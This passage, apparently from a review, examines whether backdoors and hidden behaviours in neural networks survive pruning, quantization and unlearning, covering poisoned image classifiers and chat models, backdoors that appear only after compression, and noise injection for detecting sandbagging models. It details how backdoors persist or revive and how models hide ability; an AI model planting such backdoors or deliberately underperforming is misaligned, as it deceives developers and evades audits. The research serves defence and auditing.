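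Real backdoors tend to have large weights. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, estimated how much removing each filter would increase a network's error on clean images and on triggered ones. Among filters that mattered equally for clean images, most of those that served the backdoor had larger weights. They also found filters that served both tasks, and some newer attacks whose backdoor filters had small weights.

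Two other features of the *Quarantine* experiment favour the backdoor. Each round of retraining used poisoned data, so the network could relearn the backdoor with its remaining weights. Relearning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pruning in a single step gave a similar pattern. A fixed patch in a fixed corner is also much easier to recognise than a cat or a lorry, so a nearly empty network might recognise the patch and fail at everything else. In that case, the result would show that the backdoor needs very little capacity, but not that its capacity is separate.

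### A network that always gives the same answer

The figures Chen and colleagues reported in *Quarantine* could also come from a network that assigns every image to class 1 without detecting the trigger. With ten equally common classes, such a network would have an attack success rate of 100 percent and an accuracy of 10 percent, which is close to the reported results.

Suppose the network ignores the patch and assigns 94.49 percent of all images to class 1. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 4.5 percent, if the remaining answers are all wrong, to 15.5 percent, if they are all right. The reported 11.38 percent is within that range. So a network with no working backdoor could produce both figures exactly, even without giving the same answer every time.

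The published results omit N′, the share of clean images that the pruned network assigns to class 1. The published accuracy and attack success rate are compatible with an N′ of about 10 percent, which would put H at around 0.94 and mean the backdoor survived almost intact, but also with an N′ of about 94 percent, which would make H zero.

Other studies give reason to take this possibility seriously. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, made small changes to the weights of three image classifiers, chosen to increase their errors on clean images as much as possible. The two backdoored networks' predictions mostly shifted towards the attacker's target class, even though none of the images contained a trigger, while the clean network's predictions shifted elsewhere. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*,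 trained backdoored networks to forget the ordinary task. These networks then tended to give every clean image the target label, so reliably that the researchers used this to identify the target. Both results suggest that a backdoored network may default to the target class when its ordinary abilities fail, though neither experiment pruned a network to almost nothing.

In *Quarantine*, Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on ten networks that they had not poisoned, and two of them produced a false peak in attack success. Those networks had no backdoor, so the peaks probably reflect a general lean towards class 1. But random pruning never produced a peak in poisoned networks, so removing nearly all the weights is not enough to cause one. Magnitude pruning must be keeping something connected with the backdoor, which could be the whole backdoor or only the part that pushes the output towards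 class 1.

The best evidence that the pruned network still responds to the patch comes from an attempt to reconstruct the patch. The researchers searched for the smallest pattern that would make the network assign an image to class 1. A network that always answered class 1 would need no pattern. Starting from 100 clean photographs, the search ended with a pattern of size 40.4, on a scale where the true patch would be 25. This suggests that the network did not always answer class 1, but it isn't conclusive, because such a search can stop before it reaches the smallest possible pattern.

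The same doubt applies to a lesser extent to the face network in which clean and triggered inputs shared neurons. Its attack success rate stayed high while its accuracy fell, which could partly reflect a growing tendency to name the target person for any input. That tendency cannot explain the speech result, where the attack changes each digit to the next one up, so always giving the same answer would succeed only about 10 percent of the time. It also cannot explain the main pruning results from 2018, because those networks remained accurate.

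Another way to rule out a constant answer is to use a backdoor with many possible targets. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) developed an attack that lets the attacker choose any class as the target for each image. They count success across all possible targets, so a network stuck on one class would score only 10 percent on a ten-class task. When they deleted dormant neurons, accuracy fell more than attack success did. This is more convincing evidence that a backdoor can outlast the ordinary task, though the attacker controlled the training and could optimise the triggers and the network together.

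### Removing sensitive neurons

Wu and Wang based a pruning method on the drift towards the target class. A neuron that detects the trigger may be inactive on clean images but close to activating, so slightly stronger weights can activate it, as amplification may have done in the traffic-sign network. The defender can therefore look for neurons that do unusual damage when their weights change slightly, without assuming that idle neurons are responsible for the backdoor.

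Their method, adversarial neuron pruning, gives each neuron a multiplier between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It chooses the set of multipliers *m* that minimises

α L(*m*) + (1 − α) max L(*m* + δ)

Here L is the network's error on clean images, and the maximum is over small changes δ to the multipliers, of at most 0.4 each. The method also varies the neurons' biases, the constants added to their inputs. The first term preserves neurons needed to classify clean images, while the second lowers the multipliers of neurons that cause large errors when disturbed. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, used 500 clean images, and deleted every neuron whose multiplier ended below 0.2. They did not retrain the network afterwards, so their results are better evidence of where a backdoor is located than fine-pruning's results.

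Researchers tested adversarial neuron pruning on six backdoors in ResNet-18, a larger relative of the network in *Quarantine*. It reduced attack success from at least 92 percent to below 1 percent for five of them and to 4 percent for the sixth, and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. Fine-pruning left attack success between 0.3 and 65 percent and lowered accuracy by 2 points. It did worst on the Blend attack, whose trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole photograph. Adversarial neuron pruning reduced that attack's success from 100 to 0.46 percent by deleting 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons.

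As a check, Wu and Wang ran the method without the second term. Attack success still fell once they deleted more than 5 percent of the neurons, but accuracy also fell noticeably. The neurons that carried the backdoor were mixed in with useful ones, and the search for sensitive neurons distinguished between them.

The results also depended on the layer pruned. In a small digit classifier, deleting two neurons from the second layer left attack success at 0.43 percent and accuracy at 99.04 percent. Deleting 150 neurons from a later, fully connected layer left attack success at 4.42 percent and reduced accuracy to 92.48 percent. A defender who examined only the later layer would have greatly underestimated how separable the backdoor was.

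Wu and Wang could remove a backdoor from MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier, by pruning less than 5 percent of its neurons. Pruning more than that greatly reduced the network's accuracy. So a backdoor can have its own neurons even in a network with few to spare.

### Backdoors that survive fine-pruning

The 2018 results did not hold everywhere. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) tested networks that classify internet traffic as harmless or malicious, and reported that pruning did not remove the backdoor at all. If separate neurons had handled the backdoor and normal classification, each neuron's activity should have correlated almost perfectly with the trigger or not at all. Many correlations fell in between, and the paper concluded that most neurons served both behaviours. A correlation alone cannot show that a neuron contributes to either behaviour, but the failure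 of pruning also suggests that the two shared neurons.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), researchers wrote backdoors directly into the weights, avoiding filters that were barely active on clean images. After fine-pruning that reduced accuracy by 5 percent, the attack success rate was still 81 to 96 percent. For ordinary backdoors planted by poisoning, it was 69 to 98 percent. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary backdoors survived better than the ones designed to avoid barely active filters. In those networks, at least, an attacker did not have to force the backdoor onto active neurons for it to survive fine-pruning.

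In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied fine-pruning and three later pruning methods to 12 existing attacks on ResNet-18 and to Grond, an attack of their own. Fine-pruning left six of the 12 existing attacks with a success rate above 90 percent. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for five of the 12 and for Grond. Accuracy stayed at about 89 percent or higher in every case except BadNets after reconstructive pruning, where it was 84 percent, so none of these networks was giving the same answer to every input.

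| Attack | No pruning | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Channel Lipschitz pruning | Reconstructive pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| Blend | 100 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 58.0 |
| WaNet | 99.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| AdvDoor | 100 | 98.7 | 28.8 | 6.1 | 44.6 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 |
| Grond | 98.0 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 85.2 |

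Channel Lipschitz pruning removes the filters whose output can change most when their input changes. It needs no data. Reconstructive pruning first degrades the network's performance on the ordinary task, then restores it by adjusting whole filters. It then deletes the filters that the second step scaled down.

The result for the Blend backdoor depended heavily on the pruning rule. After fine-pruning, the backdoor looked completely shared, with H near 1 and U at 0.98. After adversarial neuron pruning, it was almost perfectly separable, with H close to zero and U at 0.99. A failed attempt to prune a backdoor may therefore only mean that the rule chose the wrong neurons.

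Even the same pruning rule can give different results. Wu and Wang found that fine-pruning cut the success rate of the BadNets attack to 5.3 percent, while Xu and colleagues measured 71.7 percent after fine-pruning the same type of network on the same image dataset. Xu and colleagues used more clean images, so a shortage of data does not explain their weaker result. The details of the attack and fine-tuning evidently matter a great deal.

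Xu and colleagues also measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the trigger. In most backdoored networks, a few neurons changed far more than the rest. So ordinary training still tended to concentrate a backdoor, even when those neurons were not dormant enough for fine-pruning to find them. Grond is designed to prevent this concentration by repeatedly suppressing the most sensitive neurons during training, which spreads the backdoor across the network.

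Narcissus is more informative about ordinary training, because it poisons the data without changing any labels or deliberately spreading the backdoor. Its trigger is a pattern computed using another trained classifier. Such patterns can contain features that networks already associate with the target class, so the backdoor may need few new parts. AdvDoor, which uses a similar trigger, also survived fine-pruning, though the other methods weakened it considerably.

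These backdoors were still separable in some cases. On CIFAR-10, a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights cut the attack success rate to 24 percent for Narcissus and 1 percent for AdvDoor, while lowering accuracy by about 2 points. But on a larger set of photographs with 200 classes, the same method left the success rates at 83 and 99 percent.

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The trigger changed only the timing of events in recordings from a motion-sensitive camera. They altered only examples of the target class and kept the correct labels. They found that deleting the neurons that fired least on clean recordings did not remove the backdoor, and concluded that the attack had not created any dormant neurons.

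*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined "natural backdoors", patterns that make a network give a wrong answer although nobody has tampered with it. The researchers fine-pruned a range of networks, keeping the loss of accuracy below 2 percent, and then searched for patterns that still worked. One type was as effective as before, and another was only slightly weaker. Removing quiet neurons therefore left the weakness in place, which makes sense if the patterns exploit features that the network uses to classify ordinary images. Because the researchers searched again after pruning, the result does not show that any particular pattern survived.

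## Pruning and quantizing backdoored language models

A poisoned chat model can misbehave in more ways than a poisoned image classifier, which gives a wrong label. It might answer a dangerous request, refuse a harmless one or turn gloomy. Most of the experiments in this section compress poisoned chat models without using the trigger or any example of the payload, as an engineer who only wanted a smaller model would. How much of the backdoor survives depends heavily on the payload and on whether the compression deletes weights or rounds them.

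### Five ways to prune 800 models

The largest test is in *ToxScreen*, where Hughes and colleagues pruned all of their roughly 800 backdoored models in five ways. Two of these delete whole units, either attention heads or MLP layers (the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers). The other three delete single weights: the smallest in the whole model, the smallest in each layer, or a random selection. They removed 10, 50 and 90 percent, and compared attack success and MMLU scores with those of the unpruned models.

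The table shows their averages at 50 percent for two payloads: complying with harmful requests and answering ordinary questions in an extremely negative tone. The "raw share left" is attack success after pruning divided by attack success before. U is the share of intended ability that survives pruning, calculated with 0.25 as the score for guessing on four-option questions and 0.58 as the score before pruning.

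| Payload | What was pruned | Attack success | Raw share left | MMLU after | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | Attention heads | 21% → 10% | 0.48 | 0.43–0.45 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Complies with harmful requests | MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 0.33 | 0.43–0.45 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Complies with harmful requests | Single weights, whole model | 21% → 2% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Negative tone | Heads or MLP layers | 46% → 26% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

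Hughes and colleagues concluded that the compliance backdoor is more localised than general ability, because the pruned models kept about 75 percent of their MMLU score while attack success fell by half or more. But random guessing would give 43 percent of the original score. Only about 58 percent of the ability above chance remains, so the gap between the backdoor and general ability is smaller than it looks. When they pruned single weights across the whole model, the backdoor nearly disappeared, but so did general ability. The negative-tone backdoor shows no gap, which agrees with their conclusion that it is at least as spread out as general ability.

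The raw share only approximates H, the surviving share of the hidden behaviour, because calculating H also requires the rate at which the payload appears without the trigger. *ToxScreen* reports that rate only before pruning and only for the strongest backdoor of each kind in each base model. For compliance, the rate ranges from 0 to 45 percent.

This gap in the data could change the conclusion, because the published figures are compatible with H being either below or above U. Suppose the compliance models complied with 5 percent of untriggered harmful requests before pruning, so that the trigger added 16 points. If pruning the attention heads left that 5 percent unchanged, the trigger would add 5 points afterward, and H would be 0.31, well below U. If pruning instead damaged the models so that they gave usable harmful answers only when triggered, the trigger would account for all 10 points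 of remaining compliance, and H would be 0.63, slightly above U.

The averages also don't show how results varied between models. The strongest compliance backdoor in each of the six base models succeeded on 22 to 82 percent of triggered requests, so an average of 21 percent must include many models whose backdoors barely worked. A fall from 21 to 10 percent could mean that every backdoor lost half its strength, or that half of them vanished and the rest were untouched. The second would suggest that some backdoors are separable and others are not.

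At 90 percent pruning, MMLU accuracy fell to chance, yet attack success for the negative tone rose to between 61 and 81 percent. Hughes and colleagues describe the backdoor as persisting and sometimes growing stronger, which would mean the trigger had more influence on a badly damaged model than on an intact one. A simpler explanation is that the pruned models produced broken text, which the judge, another language model, scored as extremely negative whether or not the trigger was present. Only the rate of such scores without the trigger could show which explanation is right. The same check is needed for the classifier in *Quarantine*, which may have assigned nearly every image to one class.

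Broken text would instead lower the compliance score, because the judge checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request, which a ruined model can't do. Under heavy pruning, the compliance payload would therefore seem to disappear while the other seemed to grow, even if the trigger no longer affected either one.

### The same triggers with two payloads

An earlier benchmark, *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), offers a better comparison because it changes the payload while keeping the same five kinds of trigger. Li, Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. When the trigger was present, one set of models refused harmless requests and another complied with harmful ones.

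The researchers then removed half the weights with Wanda, calibrated on Wikipedia text, or rounded the weights to 4 bits. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for the models that refuse harmless requests.

| Trigger | No compression | Pruned with Wanda | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up word | 94.5 | 22.0 | 97.9 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 99.0 | 29.5 | 95.4 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 54.9 | 3.5 | 43.2 |
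| One of these three, chosen at random | 89.9 | 32.5 | 93.2 |
| All three together | 82.2 | 48.5 | 77.8 |
| Average | 84.1 | 27.2 | 81.5 |

Pruning removed about two thirds of the backdoor's effect, but rounding removed almost none. Before compression, the models refused no more than 3 percent of untriggered requests. Pruning is unlikely to have made them refuse many more, so H after pruning is probably close to 0.3.

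U is harder to estimate because the benchmark measured only perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity rose from 7.7 to 11.9, which is a clear loss but can't be converted into a share of ability. If these models lost as much ability as the Wanda-pruned Llama in *UniComp*, U would be 0.84 on knowledge questions and 0.40 on reasoning. An H of 0.3 would then be below U on both tests, though only slightly on reasoning.

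This is some of the better evidence that a backdoor in a language model can be separable. It also fits the prediction about Wanda, which deletes weights whose input signal is absent from the calibration text. The backdoor that responded to all three triggers together survived best and kept 59 percent of its success, while the one that responded to the year kept 6 percent. Perhaps a backdoor with several cues can lose one and still work. If so, the others may have failed early because they were brittle.

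Pruning and quantizing appear to have had little effect on the models backdoored to comply with harmful requests. The benchmark's table of defences shows their average attack success falling from 96 percent to 86 after pruning and 83 after quantizing, but the starting figures in that table exactly match the paper's results for a different payload, misclassifying the sentiment of a text. The paper's separate results for harmful requests put the starting average at 84 percent, close to the averages after pruning and quantizing.

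The same kind of pruning, on the same base model with the same triggers, greatly weakened the refusal payload but seemed to leave the harmful-answer payload intact. Li and colleagues attribute this to how much the outputs vary. A refusal is always more or less the same sentence, which gives a defence a fixed link to break, while harmful answers vary with the request.

Another possible reason is that pruning also damages the model's ordinary refusals. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) reports that pruning can modestly increase harmful compliance even in models nobody has tampered with. A backdoored model that loses its trigger recogniser should go back to refusing, but if pruning has weakened its refusals, it may keep complying even without a working backdoor. This confusion doesn't arise when the payload is a refusal, because a model that can no longer refuse answers the harmless question.

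Untriggered compliance rates after compression would distinguish these explanations. Before any defence, the models complied with 33 percent of harmful requests without the trigger, and the trigger added 51 points. If pruning raised the untriggered rate to 60 percent, the trigger would add only 26 points to reach the observed 86, and H would be about 0.5. Pruning would then have removed about half the backdoor without reducing attack success. Li and colleagues report no untriggered rates after compression, so this remains a guess.

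In *ToxScreen*, pruning reduced compliance with harmful requests, but the pruned models had also lost about 40 percent of their measured ability, and writing a harmful answer takes ability. Attack success for this payload therefore depends on the strength of the trigger, the strength of the model's refusals and the competence of its answers, and compression affects all three.

### Pruning attention heads in a text classifier

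A text classifier avoids most of these complications. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) uses BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. Its backdoors make it label negative sentences positive when they have an unusual grammatical structure or read like the Bible or poetry, with no telltale word in either case.

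The researchers compared six methods of choosing which attention heads to delete, none of which used the trigger. The method that worked best against the grammatical trigger measured how much the error on clean sentences depended on each head, then deleted the heads that mattered least. It stopped before accuracy on a validation set fell below 85 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned the pruned model on clean data.

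The table shows the percentage of negative sentences that the model labelled positive, comparing the best pruning method for each trigger with fine-tuning alone.

| Treatment | Grammatical trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| Best pruning method, then fine-tuning | 31.7 | 28.1 |

Accuracy was between 91 and 93 percent throughout. Pruning clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, did nearly as well without pruning. The remaining differences of 1.7 and 0.1 points are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 4 points for the higher learning rate.

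Chapagain and colleagues also tried deleting more heads in the deeper layers, assuming that backdoors are mostly located there, but this was among the weaker methods against both triggers. It is also unclear how much of the backdoor remained in any of these models, because even an untampered classifier would misclassify some negative sentences rewritten as scripture. The results show that a defender can weaken these backdoors with little downside, but they give little reason to think that particular heads contain them.

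### What happens to a small change when weights are rounded

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits had almost no effect on the backdoors in *BackdoorLLM*, but it can almost completely undo other kinds of training. The difference comes from how much training changes the weights.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* describes a scheme in which the step, or gap between permitted values, is the largest weight in a group divided by 8 at 4 bits and by 128 at 8 bits. If the largest weight is 200, the steps are 25 and about 1.6. Now suppose further training lowers two weights in the group by 6 units each.

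| | Before training | After training | 4-bit value before and after | 8-bit value before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 30 | 24 | 25 → 25 | 29.7 → 23.4 |
| Second weight | 38 | 32 | 50 → 25 | 37.5 → 31.3 |

At 8 bits, both changes survive nearly intact. At 4 bits, the first disappears because 30 and 24 both round to 25. The second becomes four times too large because 38 is just above 37.5, where rounding switches from 25 to 50.

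A change smaller than half a step can therefore vanish, but doesn't always. *QUAIL* (2026), a paper on making unlearning survive rounding, describes a significant probability that the old and new weights round to the same value.

### Unlearning that rounding undoes

Developers usually change a model's weights very little when making it unlearn something, because larger changes damage its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports learning rates of 0.00001 or less in three common benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B.

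The researchers tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods included a penalty for forgetting things the model was meant to keep. After unlearning with these four, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they should have lost, and 4-bit rounding raised that to 83 percent.

The researchers gave one of the Harry Potter models the beginnings of passages from the novels and scored how closely its continuations matched the real text, with 100 as a perfect match.

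| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model looked as if it had never seen the novels, but rounding it to 4 bits restored 89 percent of what the original model could recite when rounded the same way. Two more elaborate rounding methods, which use sample text to reduce errors, gave similar results on the news articles.

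The rounding also reversed the side effects of unlearning. On questions about related material the model was supposed to keep, unlearning had lowered its score from 66.9 to 33.7. After 4-bit rounding, the unlearned model scored 51.3, almost the same as the original model's 50.5 after the same rounding. This suggests that rounding cancelled the update as a whole rather than affecting only a part of the network where forgetting was located.

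The two methods without the penalty support this explanation. One destroyed all of the model's knowledge, and rounding restored none of it, presumably because the weights had moved too far. Coarse weight storage, the cause given in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing*, may also have contributed to the failure of the gentler updates.

Later work confirms the failure but shows that it is avoidable. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and again found that 4-bit rounding restored forgotten content but 8-bit did not. None of the methods combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding. When they tuned for resistance, the model's accuracy collapsed on what it should have kept.

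Other unlearning methods have come closer to withstanding quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports forgetting that largely survives both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding brought back none of the novels but some of the news articles, raising the score for reciting them from 1.1 to 5.8. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes training a model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on what it has forgotten. The method does this by perturbing only about 0.1 percent of the weights.

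*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures the share of edited weights whose rounded values change. In a small Llama model, edits concentrated in selected layers changed more rounded values than edits spread thinly over the whole network. By the same reasoning, a backdoor that consists of large changes to a few weights should survive rounding, even though the right kind of pruning could remove it. The refusal backdoors in *BackdoorLLM* followed that pattern.

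However, the training method alone may explain their survival. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002, 20 times the highest rate in the unlearning benchmarks. The comparison is rough because they trained small add-on matrices rather than the full weights, but it suggests that their updates were too large for rounding to erase.

Rounding could also bring a backdoor back. Suppose the developers of the date model discover how it responds to 2027 and train it to refuse in that case too. If they keep the updates small to protect its other abilities, the model could pass every test at full precision but comply again once a user rounds it to 4 bits. None of the unlearning experiments above tried this with a backdoor, but rounding can erase small updates in the same way.

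### Backdoors written into the weights

In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents edited backdoors directly into the weights of models that process images and text. Some of these models moderate content and others read text in images. The researchers then quantized the edited models to 8 and 4 bits.

One content moderator, edited by Claude Opus 5.5, kept its backdoor at both precisions, with an attack success rate of 100 percent. On clean inputs, its answers matched the unedited model's at least 98 percent of the time. Most of the other moderators stopped working. At 4 bits, one model edited by Claude Mythos 5.2 labelled every input safe, and another produced only malformed output. The paper concludes that rounding either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model.

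The second outcome probably has more to do with how the edited weights interacted with a particular rounding method than with whether the hidden and intended behaviours share parts of the network. A shared backdoor would also make both behaviours disappear together, but the unedited versions of these models worked at both precisions, so the edits must have made the weights unusually sensitive to rounding. PaliGemma, one of the text readers, kept its backdoor at 4 bits, with 96 percent success, but lost it at 8 bits, which normally does less damage. At 8 bits, only 39 percent of its clean answers matched those of the unedited model.

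### Adding noise to find hidden ability

Random noise is another way to damage a network without knowing what behaviour is hidden in it. Researchers have used it to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. If noise disrupts the sandbagging before it disrupts the underlying ability, the model's score should rise.

Tice and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried this on multiple-choice tests. They added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of ordinary models and of models that had been told or trained to sandbag. Ordinary models tended to get worse, while sandbagging models sometimes improved. They measured the effect with an improvement ratio,

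ξ = (highest accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise)

and regarded it as a reliable signal that works across models. A small replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, found the same effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had instructions to do badly on school maths problems, though only for some random choices of noise.

The effect is much weaker when the underperformance comes from training. Roger (2025), in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, added noise to a model's internal activity instead of its weights. The noise clearly helped when the prompt told the model to answer like a toddler who can't count, at least on arithmetic without written reasoning. Roger also tested a password-locked model, which was trained to do badly at maths unless the prompt contains a password. On 32 problems, noise did not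 help when the model always gave its most likely answer, and helped only slightly when it answered with some randomness, even with the best of 100 noise patterns.

A commenter on Roger's post reported raising a password-locked model's score on a maths benchmark from 3 to 23 percent by searching for an effective change to its activations. The ability was therefore still accessible, though random damage rarely uncovered it.

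The most thorough test is in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained models to underperform, and another tried to identify them. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task and Oak on only one. After the game, the researchers added noise to both models and compared tasks where each was sandbagging with tasks where it was not.

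The average improvement ratio was 1.094 for the first group and 1.038 for the second. The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups overlap widely, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.08. The researchers judged the method unreliable and unable to tell sandbagging from an ordinary failure to elicit a model's full ability. Noise typically doubled the score of models that had only been instructed to sandbag.

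The ratio is also biased upward because it uses the best result from several attempts. Suppose an honest model scores 60 percent without noise, and 62, 57, 64 and 58 percent at four noise levels. Its ratio is 64/60, or 1.07, although the four noisy scores average only about 60 percent. A tester would need to know how large a ratio to expect from an honest model on the same test, but testers usually don't have an honest copy to measure.

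Noise sometimes also improves models that aren't hiding any ability. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method that improves models through random changes to their weights, and argues that it doesn't work by undoing sandbagging. The main reason given is that the method also works on OLMo3-7B Base, whose training data and code are public and contain no sign of training to underperform. If small changes to an ordinary model's weights can improve it, an improvement after adding noise is weak evidence that the model was hiding anything.

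In these results, some hidden behaviours were more fragile than others. An instruction in the prompt is easy to disrupt, but Cedar's and Oak's underperformance was nearly as robust to noise as the abilities it concealed. Another commenter on Roger's post suggested quantizing deceptive models, arguing that deception is more complex than honesty and so should suffer first when a model loses precision. This is a version of the argument that concealment requires extra computation. But the commenter also acknowledged that on a hard task, the model's ability might collapse long before the deception does.

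### Behaviours that appear after compression

A model can also be built to behave well until someone compresses it, whereas all of the above assumes that a hidden behaviour is present before compression and may be weaker afterwards. Before pruning, the models in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* complied with harmful requests about as rarely as unmodified models, and one seemed slightly safer. After pruning, they complied with up to 96 percent of them. Other models in the study began to refuse harmless requests or insert unwanted content, with success rates of up to 98.7 and 99.5 percent respectively.

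Quantization can have the same effect. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) credits earlier work by Egashira and colleagues with the first demonstration, and extends it to multilingual models. The paper emphasises that a developer may approve a model at full precision while its users run a quantized copy that behaves differently.

In these models, compression triggers the misbehaviour. An auditor who saw no misbehaviour at full precision would have no reason to compress the model and test it again, and one who saw it only after compression could easily blame ordinary damage. Compressing an untampered model of the same kind in the same way would help distinguish a backdoor from such damage, since pruning raised harmful compliance only modestly in the unmodified models.

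## Locating and removing the parts a hidden behaviour uses

A researcher who has examples of a behaviour can measure which parts of the network produce it and remove only those. This is a stricter test of whether the behaviour shares parts with the network's other functions than compressing the whole network. Ordinary pruning can leave a removable behaviour in place because it removes the wrong parts, as happened with several image classifiers, and targeted removal is less likely to fail in this way.

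### Scoring each weight by its contribution

Orgad and colleagues studied how chat models answer harmful requests. They had a copy of each model, with its refusals disabled, answer 412 such requests. For each weight in the original model, they then estimated how much less likely those answers would become if that weight were removed.

The estimate uses the loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an answer, so a high loss means an unlikely answer. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss rises as a weight W increases. Setting W to zero changes it by −W, which changes the loss by roughly −W × ∂L/∂W. The score is this product without the minus sign, averaged over the harmful examples:

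I = W × ∂L/∂W

A negative score means that removing the weight would raise the loss, so the weight helps to produce harmful answers. A weight with a positive score helps to suppress them, so deleting such weights makes a model more harmful. Orgad and colleagues did this in one experiment to disable refusals.

Many weights that help with harmful answers also help with everything else. The researchers therefore scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight with a strong effect in either direction may be worth keeping. They kept the weights that scored highest on these instructions and pruned the rest of the weights on the harmful list.

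In an invented example with four weights, a weight goes on the harmful list if its harmful score is below −0.10, and on the protected list if its ordinary score is above 0.10.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Harmful score | Ordinary score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.01 | Prune |
| B | −0.8 | 0.30 | −0.24 | 0.40 | Keep: ordinary tasks need it |
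| C | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 | Keep: it works against harmful answers |
| D | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Keep: it hardly matters to either |

Only weight A is removed. Weight B contributes more to harmful answers, but removing it would damage the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Magnitude pruning would have removed weight C first because it is the smallest, and this would have made harmful answers more likely.

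The subtraction seems to remove a large part of the harmful list. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that list contained 0.004 percent of the weights, but the researchers report finally pruning only roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 percent across their models. If both figures count weights in the same way, at least three quarters of the weights that contributed most to Llama's harmful answers were also among those that mattered most for ordinary tasks. The harmful behaviour would then depend mostly on weights that ordinary tasks also use, along with a small separate set that it needs.

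### How much the cut removed

In a model with 8 billion parameters, the pruned share is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The models normally refuse harmful requests, so the researchers tested them with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past refusals. In one of these, prefilling, the researchers write the opening words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and how useful it was.

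With prefilling, Llama's score fell from 0.55 to 0.04, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.68 to 0.64. There is no trigger here, so H, the surviving share of the behaviour, is 0.04/0.55, or 0.07. U, the surviving share of intended ability, is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94. Harmful compliance is therefore clearly separable in this test, by the definition used throughout.

Pruning was less effective in harder tests. On a different set of harmful requests, with prefilling and disabled refusals combined, it lowered Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35, so H was about 0.5. On the same test, the pruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 0.13 and the pruned 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.46. Another jailbreak fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies. With 256 exchanges, pruning reduced harmfulness by more than 90 percent in both Qwen models but by only 44 percent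 in Llama. With 16 exchanges, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the original.

Different kinds of harmful answers seem to depend on some of the same weights. Pruning with examples of one kind of harm, such as malware, also sharply reduced harmful answers in other categories, such as hate speech. The researchers had removed any example that belonged to both categories, so a request for malware that steals personal data, for instance, could not link malware to privacy violations. The weights for different harms also overlapped substantially, but hardly overlapped with those for trivia.

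How much damage pruning appears to do depends on the test. Most benchmark scores changed little, with the largest drop in instruction following. But Orgad and colleagues also asked harmless questions about personal finance, a subject on which models learn to refuse certain requests. The pruned Llama refused 70 percent of them, up from 2 percent before pruning. The pruned Qwen models usually still answered, but the smaller one began with an apology in 73 percent of cases and the larger one in 46 percent. A value of U based on trivia does not measure this damage.

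### Controls

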